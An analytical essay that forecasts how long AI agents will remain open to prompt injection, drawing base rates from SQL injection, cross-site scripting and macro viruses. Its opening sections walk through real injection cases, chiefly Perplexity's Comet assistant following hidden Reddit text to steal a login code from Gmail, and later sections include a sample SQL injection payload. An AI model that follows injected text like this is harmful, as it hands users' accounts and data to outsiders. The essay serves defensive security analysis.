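# How long will AI agents stay easy to hack? Base rates from earlier computing platforms

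## What is being forecast, and how can past platforms help?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as by reading email, browsing the web, running code or making payments. In the best-known attack, prompt injection, an outsider places text where the model will read it, usually hidden in a page, file or message, and the model treats it as an instruction. Researchers have shown that this works on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and many smaller companies, and it still works in late 2026. Earlier computing platforms had comparable weaknesses, and we can use their history to estimate how long this one will last.

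A case from July 2025 shows how the attack works. The browser maker Brave was testing Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI assistant. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user who opens a Reddit thread and clicks a button to summarize it. One comment contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The assistant follows the instructions and opens the user's Perplexity account page, copies the email address, requests a one-time login code, finds the code in the user's Gmail, and posts both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who reads the reply can then take over the account, though the user did nothing after clicking the summary button.

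This was a proof of concept from a competitor, but the repair still went badly. Perplexity made a first fix two days after Brave's report, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. On 13 August, a later version seemed to work. Brave published its findings a week later, then tested again and found that Comet was still not fully protected against this kind of attack.

### How a hidden sentence becomes an action

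Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model writes a request for an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text before the next step. People also use the word for a browser feature or a substitute for human staff, but the loop matters most for security because every result is another chance for an outsider to get text in front of the model.

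The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single piece of text, and it can't reliably tell which instructions come from the user. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was told to translate a passage but instead followed an order inside the passage to write something else. A day later, on 12 September, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the name from SQL injection, in which a website's database executes a visitor's input as a command. Both flaws come from combining trusted instructions and untrusted input in a single string. The standard fix for SQL injection keeps the two apart, but language models have no equivalent yet and may never get one.

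Goodside's examples are direct prompt injection, because the person typing is the attacker. Early attacks of this kind were mostly pranks, such as Twitter users getting a recruitment firm's bot to give absurd replies. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed that text hidden from visitors to a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the assistant read the page. A single poisoned page can compromise every user whose assistant retrieves it, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) use one term for both kinds in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, but the indirect kind matters most for a forecast of harm to ordinary users.

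Much the same trick worked on Comet more than two years after it worked on Bing Chat. A hijacked Bing Chat could give its user a false summary or coax out personal details, whereas a hijacked Comet could log in to accounts.

An agent that follows stray text may do little harm if it has no consequential tools. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants an algebra quiz whose file contained an extra problem that did not appear on the printed page. Both solved it, and the only harm was one unneeded answer. An agent that controls a wallet could lose money the same way. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found real websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

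*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions an attacker needs to steal data: the agent can reach private data, it reads content from strangers, and it can send information out. The Gmail inbox, the Reddit comment and the reply box met these conditions in the Comet attack. Routine tasks can meet them too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine an agent that searches a user's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One malicious file could redirect it to read other files and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft, but an agent that can delete files or spend money can still do harm without leaking anything.

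### What "badly exploitable" means

The question to forecast is how many years AI agents will stay badly exploitable after mass adoption. A platform reaches mass adoption when it has spread from enthusiasts to millions of ordinary users. It is badly exploitable as long as attackers of ordinary skill can reliably succeed against typical, up-to-date installations with default settings.

That definition excludes attacks that only an intelligence agency could carry out and break-ins at companies that ignored an available patch. A protection that users must find and switch on does not stop a platform from counting as easy to hack, because most users never will.

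"Reliably" should describe the chance of success over as many attempts as an ordinary attacker can make, rather than on a single try, because the same injected text may fail on one run and work on the next. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that success reaches about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly one half. A defence that blocks 93% of attempts would then still let through about half of the attackers who try ten times. An attacker who plants text on a busy page gets a new attempt with every agent that visits.

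Two other thresholds have some appeal. The strictest would call agents insecure as long as any successful attack exists. Security engineers often think this way, and with reason, because in web security, as Willison remarks, a filter that catches 95% of attacks earns a failing grade. But this threshold is useless for a forecast, because no platform ever becomes free of successful attacks. In a memory overflow, for example, an attacker's data spills over and the processor runs it as code. According to text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, a post by a browser-security specialist at Microsoft, processors gained a feature for separating data from code about twenty years ago, and the list of further mitigations has only grown since. Under the strictest threshold, none of that work would count, and every past platform's insecure period would be recorded as not yet over.

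The opposite choice is to call agents secure after a year without a large breach. This measures something people care about, but it depends heavily on luck. If the chance of a large breach is one half in any given year and nobody improves anything, half of all years will still pass without one, as will a quarter of all two-year periods. Attackers also prefer the easiest way to make money, so a year without a large breach of agents may only mean that using stolen passwords is still more profitable.

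Counting the flaws that vendors admit to would also be misleading. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, starting from a request to summarise a website. Anthropic said the behaviour is working as designed, so a count of acknowledged flaws would leave it out. When vendors do act, the count is misleading in the other direction. Willison (2025) lists seventeen cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data escaped. Each fix dealt with one bug in one product but left the vulnerability class, meaning the kind of flaw that recurs across many products, in place.

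Applying the chosen threshold takes judgement. "Ordinary skill" and "typical" are imprecise, so two careful people could date the end of the same vulnerability class a year or two apart. That margin is acceptable if the durations run to many years.

### Starting from other cases

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two kinds of evidence that a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case at hand. Distributional information, or the base rate, concerns how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. The cases chosen for comparison are called the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information even when it is available. Forecasting from the reference class later became known as taking the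 outside view.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an embarrassing example from Kahneman's own experience. The members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel each estimated how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar projects had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he had no reason to think this team was better than the others. The team continued and finished after eight years. The expert had already known about the earlier projects when he made his first estimate, but he hadn't used that knowledge.

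It is safer to base the first estimate on earlier platforms than on the details of AI agents. A plan finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong, and people who study the plan in detail tend to underestimate how many things can. A security fix also depends on several steps: somebody has to invent it, vendors have to ship it, they have to switch it on by default, and old installations have to disappear. If each of those four steps had an 80% chance of happening on schedule, independently of the others, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Adding a margin to a detail-based estimate afterwards rarely helps enough, because the corrected figure stays too close to the original.

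Details of the case then move the estimate, by an amount that depends on how much such details usually predict. Kahneman and Tversky's rule is that the forecast should fall between the class average and the value the case suggests, and nearer the average when predictability is low. Written as a formula,

estimate = m + r × (c − m),

where m is the class average, c is the figure that the case alone would suggest, and r runs from 0 (details predict nothing) to 1 (details predict perfectly). To take invented numbers, if past weaknesses lasted 12 years on average, a close study of AI agents suggested 4, and r were 0.25, the estimate would be 10 years.

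Both sources are cautious about applying this method to a new technology. Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems were essentially unique, such as predicting when someone would find a cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg, who developed the method for transport projects, warns that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. He also asks for enough past cases to be statistically meaningful. The reference class for AI agents has only four cases: injection flaws in web applications, macro viruses in office documents, permission abuse on phones, and insecure connected devices. With so few cases, any average should have wide margins of error.

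The four platforms do resemble AI agents in relevant ways, however. The web flaws and macro viruses arose where a system mixed data with commands, as happens in prompt injection. The text/plain post draws the parallel with cross-site scripting (XSS), in which other visitors' browsers run an attacker's input to a website as a program. Its author does not know whether a language model could keep data and commands apart. Phones and connected devices resemble agents in another way, because their problems came from software with more authority than it needed and from products that shipped with weak defaults. Kahneman and Tversky also suggest changing the quantity being predicted when cases look too different to compare. Years spent badly exploitable can be compared across platforms, unlike counts of infected documents and hijacked cameras.

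### Five dates, and where to start the clock

Computer security researchers have long tracked weaknesses by dating their milestones. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) models the life cycle of individual flaws and uses three case studies to show that systems often remain vulnerable long after a fix is available. The same approach works for a whole class of vulnerabilities, using five dates.

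| Date | The year in which… |
|---|---|
| Described | someone first explained the vulnerability class in public |
| Mass harm | attackers first used it to hurt people or organisations on a large scale |
| Structural fix | a change of design became available that removes the cause, as opposed to a filter that catches some attacks |
| Fix by default | that protection began to work without the user or developer switching it on |
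| Declined | the class stopped being badly exploitable |

The third and fourth dates can be far apart. For example, Content Security Policy, a browser feature that limits which scripts a page may run, helps against cross-site scripting, but only on sites whose developers opt in. The fifth date covers one vulnerability class rather than crime in general, because attackers who lose one route often move to another. Some classes have no fifth date yet, so their history gives only a minimum duration.

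Even the first date can be uncertain, though a gap of a few months hardly matters over a long history. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) documents that the security company privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Goodside's examples made it public four months later, and the indirect version followed in February 2023.

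The choice of starting event matters far more. In a hypothetical case, someone describes a vulnerability class in 2000, its platform reaches mass adoption in 2004, mass harm begins in 2010, and the class starts to decline in 2015. The weakness lasted fifteen years counted from description, eleven from mass adoption and five from mass harm. All three figures are correct, but they differ by up to ten years.

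Mass adoption is the best starting point for the forecast, because that is when ordinary people become exposed to the risk. The date of first description depends on when a researcher happened to look, which may be long before the platform matters to anyone. Counting from mass harm leaves out the years when users were exposed but attackers had not yet targeted them, and the date of mass harm also depends on luck.

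The count has to start from the same kind of event for AI agents as for past platforms. In the imaginary history, the problem faded 15 years after it was described and five years after it caused mass harm. Prompt injection was named in 2022, so counting from description in both cases gives 2037. Adding the five years to 2022 would give 2027, but that mixes an interval measured from mass harm with a date of description.

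## How long did injection flaws last in web applications?

SQL injection stayed badly exploitable for about 17 years after database-backed websites came into wide use, even though programmers had a sound fix for most of that time. Cross-site scripting (XSS) has been a problem for longer and may still be one. Both durations are hard to estimate because the evidence conflicts. The best-known ranking still puts these two flaws at the top, while a British government expert describes SQL injection as rare in websites.

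### How SQL injection works, and what stops it

Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. When a visitor logs in, a carelessly written site builds the query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a template. If Maria enters her name and the password "tulip", the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'maria' AND password = 'tulip'`

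The database looks for a user with that name and password, and the site lets Maria in if there is one. The quotation marks show where each value begins and ends. A customer called O'Brien can break this form by accident, because the apostrophe ends the value early and the leftover letters make no sense as a command. An attacker breaks it on purpose by typing `maria' --` as the name and leaving the password empty:

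`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'maria' --' AND password = ''`

Two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database ignores. This removes the password check, so the site logs the attacker in as Maria. With other inputs, an attacker can copy or delete the whole database.

A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the data separately.

1. The site sends the command with placeholders where the values will go: `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?`
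2. The database works out the structure of the command, including the password check, before it receives anything the visitor typed. Programmers call a command prepared in this way a prepared statement.
3. The site sends the visitor's two entries.
4. The database compares the entries with its stored names and passwords. It never reads them as part of a command.

The attacker's `maria' --` is now an odd name that no user has, and the login fails. O'Brien can log in too.

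The alternative is to filter out dangerous characters before pasting the text into the query. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes such filters as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. Parameterised queries work without detecting attacks, which is why they count as a structural fix. But a site with a hundred queries is still vulnerable if one of them pastes text together.

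### Why cross-site scripting is harder to remove

An XSS attack targets a site's other visitors. Suppose a news site copies readers' comments straight into its pages, and one reader posts a comment that contains a small program. Every later visitor's browser receives the program as part of the page, cannot distinguish it from the site's own code, and runs it with the same access. The program can then read what the visitor sees on that site or act in the visitor's name.

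The usual defence is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with codes that make the browser display them. The right replacement depends on whether the text will appear in the body of the page, inside a link or inside a script, and the programmer has to get it right everywhere the site shows something a user supplied. Database queries usually sit in a smaller part of the code.

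*Have things changed now?* (Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda, 2012) reports that applications with reported XSS flaws had an average of 4.88 vulnerable input parameters, against 3.45 in applications with reported SQL injection flaws. These figures count only the vulnerable parameters that someone had found and described, so they are a crude measure of how much developers had to defend.

### Description, fix and harm

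*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) is usually treated as the first public description of SQL injection. Its author, a hacker using a pseudonym, published it in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998. Millions of people were already shopping and reading email on websites by then, so the flaw was publicly described at about the same time as the web reached mass adoption. Wenz, in *Awareness for Web Security*, also dates the term "cross-site scripting" to 1998, though other accounts say 2000.

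Prepared statements, the structural fix for SQL injection, were available early. MySQL, a free database popular with website builders, introduced them in a test version in June 2004, according to CISA and the FBI. Java programmers could use them from the late 1990s, so for them the fix was older than the *Phrack* article. But many programmers did not know they needed it. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, an early paper for the Black Hat security conference, Litchfield called the flaw "all too common" and blamed a lack of understanding or even complete ignorance of the problem.

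Prepared statements were also optional. A programmer could still paste strings together, and the result worked until somebody attacked it. Safe defaults arrived with frameworks, the ready-made code on which programmers build applications. Wenz explains that many applications now reach their database through an object-relational mapper, a component that writes the SQL for the programmer, which makes SQL injection much harder, though still possible. Frameworks such as Angular, React and Vue.js similarly make XSS harder by escaping output automatically. Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, began to escape output by default in 2010, and React followed in 2013. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) points out that almost nobody now writes an application from scratch, and that frameworks often handle storing and displaying data.

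Around 2010 is a fair start date for safe defaults against both flaws. There is no exact year because each framework made the change separately and existing sites had to be rewritten to benefit.

Mass harm is easier to date for XSS than for SQL injection. In October 2005 the Samy worm spread through the social network MySpace. Its script copied itself into the profile of anyone who viewed an infected one. The worm did little beyond adding its author as a friend, but it reached about a million profiles within a day. SQL injection has no comparable first event. Scholte and colleagues cite an estimate by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that up to 60% of internet attacks targeted web applications by 2009. Mass harm from SQL injection therefore probably began between 2005 and 2009.

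### Reports did not fall as expected

By the end of 2009, programmers had been warned about SQL injection for eleven years and, on MySQL, had had a fix for five. Scholte and colleagues studied whether this had made web applications safer. They took all 39,081 entries from 1998 to 2009 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which builds on the public catalogue of individual software vulnerabilities (CVEs). After excluding 1,301 entries for which they could not find a disclosure date, they identified 5,413 reports of cross-site scripting (XSS) and 4,825 of SQL injection.

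The researchers expected reports of injection flaws to follow a bell curve, with few reports while the flaws were obscure, a steep rise once people began to study the attacks, and a fall as developers adopted countermeasures. Reports were rare until 2004, then rose steeply until 2006 and overtook reports of memory overflows. But they did not fall significantly afterwards, and the 2009 total was comparable to that of 2006.

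One possible reason was that developers had fixed the simple flaws and attackers had moved on to subtle ones. To test this, the researchers collected the text used in the attack, or attack string, for 2,632 vulnerabilities. They classed a string as complex if it contained a trick for getting past a filter, such as encoded characters or a comment that splits a forbidden word in two. Most strings contained no such trick, which suggests that many developers weren't checking input at all. Complex strings became slightly more common for SQL injection but showed no significant increase for XSS.

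SQL injection moved towards less popular applications over the period, while the popular share of applications affected by XSS had stayed roughly constant for six years. The researchers counted an application as popular if Wikipedia had a relevant page on it or its vendor. Only 328 of the 3,021 applications affected by SQL injection were popular (11%), compared with 676 of 3,249 for XSS (21%). Teams with more users and more money apparently learned to prevent SQL injection first, and had not yet managed the same with XSS.

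The researchers also checked whether individual applications became safer with age. They traced 147 XSS and 52 SQL injection flaws through the version histories of heavily affected open-source applications, including WordPress, Joomla and Drupal. About 40% of the flaws had been there since the first release. Developers introduced the rest later, mostly with new features, so an old application could keep acquiring flaws even as people fixed the original ones.

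Flaws present from the first release took an average of 2 years to be disclosed for SQL injection and 4.33 years for XSS. Some XSS flaws were disclosed ten years after release. These averages cover only 22 SQL injection flaws and 58 XSS flaws. They also exclude flaws that nobody had found by the end of the study, so the true averages were probably higher. The gap is still consistent with XSS flaws being harder to find because they can occur in more places.

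The total number of reports stayed high because the number of vulnerable applications grew. Most of these applications had only one or two reports each. New developers kept making the same mistake in new products, despite years of awareness campaigns. Scholte and colleagues concluded that testing finished applications for security problems was not working well, and that programming languages and platforms should make the mistake impossible. Frameworks with safe defaults later did much of this.

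The researchers sorted reports mainly by keyword. When they checked 682 by hand, only 17 were in the wrong category, but they could not measure how many relevant reports the keywords had missed. A more serious limitation is that a database of reports contains no information about applications without reports. If the number of web applications grew quickly between 2006 and 2009, a constant number of reports could mean that a falling share of applications was vulnerable.

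### Rare in websites, yet second in the rankings

The same limitation explains an apparent contradiction between two publications from December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, that a decade of compromises and data leaks then led to better defaults, and that the flaw is now rare in websites. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, ranked XSS first and SQL injection second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is MITRE's list of kinds of flaws.

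There is no newer ranking to settle the matter. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), updated on 28 October 2026, does not announce a 2026 edition.

The two publications measure different things. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula for the ranking:

score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency is the number of CVEs that a kind of flaw caused, and severity is the average rating of those CVEs for how much damage an attacker could do. MITRE rescales both so that the lowest value among all kinds of flaws becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The formula does not include the number of products in which that kind of flaw could have occurred.

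A rising count of reported flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how many products exist. Suppose 20% of 1,000 web products have an SQL injection flaw, which produces 200 reports. Some years later, 4% of 10,000 products have one, which produces 400 reports. The count has doubled, but the share of vulnerable products has fallen by four fifths.

The CVE catalogue has grown enormously. MITRE's 2025 ranking used 39,080 CVEs from the year to June 2025, almost exactly the number that Scholte and colleagues had for the twelve years from 1998 to 2009. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), XSS gained over 3,000 CVEs compared with the previous year's list, and SQL injection gained almost 1,000. MITRE attributes part of the increase to the growth of the whole catalogue and part to changes in how flaws were classified. The catalogue mainly covers flaws in products that many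 customers install and rarely includes a flaw in one company's own website, whereas David C was writing about websites in general.

The share of applications with the flaw is a better test of his claim. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, collected test results on more than 2.8 million applications and counted each application once per kind of flaw, however many instances it had. Its "injection" category, which includes both XSS and SQL injection, fell from third place in 2021 to fifth, even though it has more CVEs than any other category. OWASP describes XSS as high in frequency and low in impact, and SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact.

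The fall to fifth place is weak evidence on its own, because misconfiguration and software supply-chain failures moved above injection while its order relative to two neighbouring categories stayed the same. OWASP's description of SQL injection as infrequent is more informative, and it is consistent with the NCSC's view. The data are biased, though, because security companies and other volunteers contributed them, and tested applications are probably safer than untested ones.

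MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) analyses 182 entries from CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. OS command injection, in which an operating system executes an outsider's input, was the most common cause, with 20 entries. XSS came tenth with seven, and SQL injection was outside the top ten with four.

| Measure | XSS | SQL injection |
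|---|---|---|
| Number of CVEs, weighted by severity (MITRE, 2025) | 1st | 2nd |
| Frequency in tested applications (OWASP, 2025) | high | low |
| Known exploitation, out of 182 vulnerabilities (MITRE, 2025 list) | 10th, with 7 | outside the top ten, with 4 |

Numbers this small can change a lot from one year to the next. SQL injection was eighth in the previous year's list, and XSS was outside the top ten (MITRE, 2024). MITRE also gives reasons why reports and exploitation differ. Scanning tools find some flaws more easily than others, attackers prefer flaws that let them run their own code, and some attacks are harder to detect.

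Old mistakes in general still matter, even though the figures for SQL injection are low. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue come from kinds of flaws that have appeared in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. These include injection, defined broadly enough to cover operating-system commands. CISA also found that most compromises in 2024 and 2025 came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known vulnerabilities, rather than from advanced attackers.

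The badly exploitable period is defined by typical installations, so the share of applications that are vulnerable matters most in measuring its length. That share has fallen for SQL injection. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is still common, though usually less harmful.

### MOVEit, nineteen years after the fix

Even a rare flaw can cause great harm if it occurs in a widely used product, and counts of vulnerabilities do not measure that harm. In 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p used SQL injection to break into MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program from Progress Software. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports that Progress patched three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June, and that Cl0p claimed responsibility during those weeks. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95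 million affected people.

The attack came 19 years after MySQL introduced prepared statements and more than 24 years after the *Phrack* article. It prompted the March 2024 alert, in which CISA and the FBI urged senior executives at software companies to have their code formally reviewed. The agencies noted that others had considered SQL injection an "unforgivable" vulnerability since at least 2007, and they blamed its survival on developers' inattention. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* has since added a 2025 SQL injection flaw in Fortinet's FortiWeb, a firewall that protects web applications.

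MOVEit shows that a vulnerability class can keep causing serious harm for years after it has declined. It does not show that SQL injection was still badly exploitable in 2023, because an organised gang had found an unknown flaw in one widely used product. That is very different from an ordinary attacker reliably breaking into typical websites.

### The five dates for web injection

| Date | SQL injection | XSS |
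|---|---|---|
| Described | 1998 | 1998–2000 |
| Mass harm | 2005–2009 | 2005 |
| Structural fix | 2004 on MySQL, earlier in Java | around 2010 |
| Fix by default | around 2010 | around 2010 |
| Declined | about 2015 (range 2010–2020) | no clear end by 2026 |

Automatic escaping is both the structural fix and the safe default for XSS, so both have the same date. For SQL injection, the safe default came about six years after the structural fix, because programmers had to know about prepared statements and choose to use them.

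The year of decline is the least certain entry for SQL injection. David C places the peak around 2010, so the decline can hardly have started earlier. He then describes a decade of breaches that led to better practice, which suggests that the decline was complete by about 2020. The estimate used here is the midpoint, 2015. Counted from mass adoption in about 1998, SQL injection was badly exploitable for roughly 17 years (range 12 to 22). About eleven of those years came after MySQL had the fix, and about five came after safe defaults began to spread. Counting from mass harm instead gives six to ten years.

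It is safer to treat the badly exploitable period for XSS as unfinished, with a minimum length of 28 years. OWASP still finds the flaw often, and Wenz calls it an ongoing problem. Trusted Types, a browser feature that offers some protection against XSS, still required extra configuration in Firefox when he wrote about the 2025 list. One could argue instead that the period ended in the late 2010s, after about 20 years, because a typical new website uses a framework that escapes output by default. The 17-year figure for SQL injection is firmer, since both the NCSC and OWASP support the view that its badly exploitable period has ended.

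## Why did macro viruses fade, return and fade again?

Macro viruses, which spread inside office documents, faded twice, whereas SQL injection faded once and slowly. They dominated virus counts in the late 1990s and had almost disappeared by 2009, but criminals took up macros again in 2014 and relied on them until 2022. The clearest difference between these periods is that Office gave users an easy way to run a stranger's macros in the bad years but not in the quiet ones.

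### When documents became programs

A macro is a series of commands that automates a task in an application, such as formatting a report. Users can record one by performing the steps once, or write one in the application's built-in programming language. Muttik (1999) explains in *Macro Viruses* that macros became dangerous once these languages could modify files, because a macro could then copy itself from one document to another. A virus was also possible in the older Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, but its macros could reach files only through the menus, so users would have seen the infection happen on screen.

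Word also ran some macros automatically. *VBA is not dead!* (Szappanos, 2014) describes how a macro named AutoOpen runs whenever the user opens the document that contains it. A typical virus used this to copy itself into Word's global template, which Word loads every time it starts, and from there into the user's other documents. The user then spread the virus by emailing one of those documents to a colleague.

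Until the mid-1990s, people could assume that running an unknown program was risky but reading a document was safe. In December 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote a demonstration virus that spread through documents. He kept it to himself until somebody else released a similar virus, Concept, in the summer of 1995.

Macro viruses, like SQL injection, exploited systems that kept content and commands in the same place. No website owner wanted visitors to send commands to the database, but many companies depended on macros in their documents, so Microsoft could not simply remove the feature.

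### The first wave

Concept was almost harmless. According to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022), it displayed an odd dialogue box, and its code included a note that this was enough to prove its author's point. It spread so widely that Microsoft shipped it on CDs.

In early 1997 the National Computer Security Association (NCSA) surveyed 300 large North American sites by telephone. Macro viruses accounted for 80% of the infections that respondents reported. NCSA (1997) put the share of sites infected by Concept at 49%, which seems to combine the 34% of respondents who named Concept with the 15% who reported a Word macro virus without naming it. Antivirus companies were among the sponsors, and NCSA warned that respondents' estimates could be off by as much as 50%. Even so, macro viruses were clearly the most common kind of virus, though hardly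 anyone had heard of them two years earlier.

The survey also gives reason to doubt that antivirus software could contain the problem. Respondents said it protected 73% of their PCs, up from 60% a year earlier, yet monthly infections more than doubled, from about 14 to 34 per 1,000 PCs. NCSA believed that viruses would nearly disappear if just 30% of the world's PCs had current, always-on antivirus software. But much of the installed software was probably out of date and not always running. It also had to recognise a growing number of viruses, including about 5,000 macro viruses by September 1999, according to Muttik's count.

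Melissa, released in 1999, did much more damage than Concept. It emailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's contact list, and the traffic brought networks to a halt. Check Point Research cites a reported $1.1 billion in damage. Melissa's author made no money from it and received a 20-month prison sentence.

*The real reason for the decline of the macro virus* (Bontchev, 2006) puts the peak of macro viruses in April 2000. Szappanos describes a slow decline after 2001, using monthly figures collected by the trade journal *Virus Bulletin*. By either account, the first wave grew for about five years.

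### Bontchev's explanation

Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, wrote his article in reply to an editorial that gave three reasons for the decline, and he rejected all three.

The editorial's first reason was that users had become more careful. Bontchev pointed out that worms sent as executable attachments were still common, even though they infected only people who double-clicked them. It was hard to believe that users had learned to distrust Word documents but not programs.

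The second was that virus writers had become frustrated with the limits of the macro language. Bontchev replied that the language, Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), could do nearly everything a virus needed, and that a macro could install an ordinary Windows program to do the rest. The third was that mail servers were blocking Office attachments from unknown senders. Bontchev had never seen a server that did this, and thought users would protest loudly if one did.

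He instead credited one change, a setting introduced in Office 2000 that made the application ignore any macro without a digital signature from someone the user had marked as trusted. The setting was optional at first and became the default in later versions.

In his view, the crucial feature was that Office ignored the macros silently. If it had displayed a warning with a choice, most users would have clicked "OK" without thinking. The same worry applies to AI agents that ask for approval before they act. Users who don't know a document contains a macro have no reason to run it. Ignoring macros silently caused users little inconvenience because people often exchange documents but rarely macros. Companies that sold macros and users who wrote their own could sign them. A virus writer could sign a macro too, but few victims would have marked that signature as trusted.

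The record before 2000 supports him on warnings. Lagadec's *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence* notes that Office 97 already displayed a yes/no prompt before running macros, and Melissa spread anyway. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* later conceded that most people dismissed security warnings to get on with their work, and that they usually treated risky files from the internet just like safe ones from colleagues.

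The timing fits less well. Lagadec groups Office 2000 with the later versions that disabled unsigned macros by default, but Bontchev and the reference site Better Solutions say it still showed a prompt. If Bontchev is right, silent blocking became the default only with Office XP in 2001, a year after the peak. Lagadec estimates that a change to Office took two or three years to reach most computers in that period, so the new default can't have had its full effect before about 2003 or 2004. It could explain why macro viruses nearly disappeared, but something else must have started the decline. Some organisations may have switched on blocking early, and some virus writers may have moved to the executable worms that Bontchev mentions.

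According to Microsoft, most IT departments before 2007 chose a middle option that let users decide whether to allow macros. If so, silent blocking protected fewer offices than you would expect from the default setting.

Check Point Research instead argues that macro viruses faded because cybercrime turned from pranks to profit around 2000, and macros could not record keystrokes or steal card details. Criminals may have believed at the time that macros had these limits, but Bontchev points out that a macro can install another program, which is how the second wave worked.

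### The prompt comes back

Office 2007 ended silent blocking as the default. According to Microsoft, the versions just before it disabled unsigned macros and gave users no option to enable them. From Office 2007 on, documents opened with macros disabled, and a bar at the top showed that Office had blocked something. Users could click the bar, read a warning and enable the macros. Administrators could still choose silent blocking, according to Microsoft's *Plan security settings for ActiveX controls, add-ins, and macros*.

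Microsoft had sensible reasons for the change. It wanted people to be able to read a document before deciding anything about it, and one of its stated principles was to avoid asking questions that users might not be able to answer. Users saw fewer prompts under the new design than under the old one, but they regained a choice that the previous default had removed. Office 2010 then made that choice easier with a single "Enable Content" button.

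| Office version | What happened by default to an unsigned macro | Macro malware at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | yes/no prompt | spreading fast |
| 2000 | prompt, with silent blocking as an option | at its peak |
| XP and 2003 | silently ignored | declining, then rare |
| 2007 | blocked, but users could enable it through a bar | rare |
| 2010 to early 2022 | blocked, but users could enable it with one click | returned in 2014 |
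| Since 2022, on Windows | blocked in files from the internet, with no button to enable it | rare again by 2023 |

In July 2014, Szappanos documented the return of macro malware, which he had considered practically extinct for five years. At least 75 variants had appeared since the end of January. They were small programs that downloaded other malware, such as software for stealing bank logins. Unlike the old viruses, they didn't copy themselves, and they needed the victim's help to start. One document showed a blurred transaction report and told the reader to enable macros to see it clearly, with an arrow pointing to where to click.

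The revival seems to have begun with very few people. Of the 74 documents that Szappanos examined, 60 belonged to one family, and all 60 listed the same author in their properties. Others soon joined in. Chantry (2014) reported that macros rose from about 6% of document malware in June to 28% in July. In *Macro malware on the rise again*, Grooten (2014) reported that by November macros were delivering both banking malware and ransomware. Grooten didn't blame the victims, because software often disabled useful features for security reasons. People sometimes had to enable one just to print a downloaded document, so they had learned that clicking through was normal.

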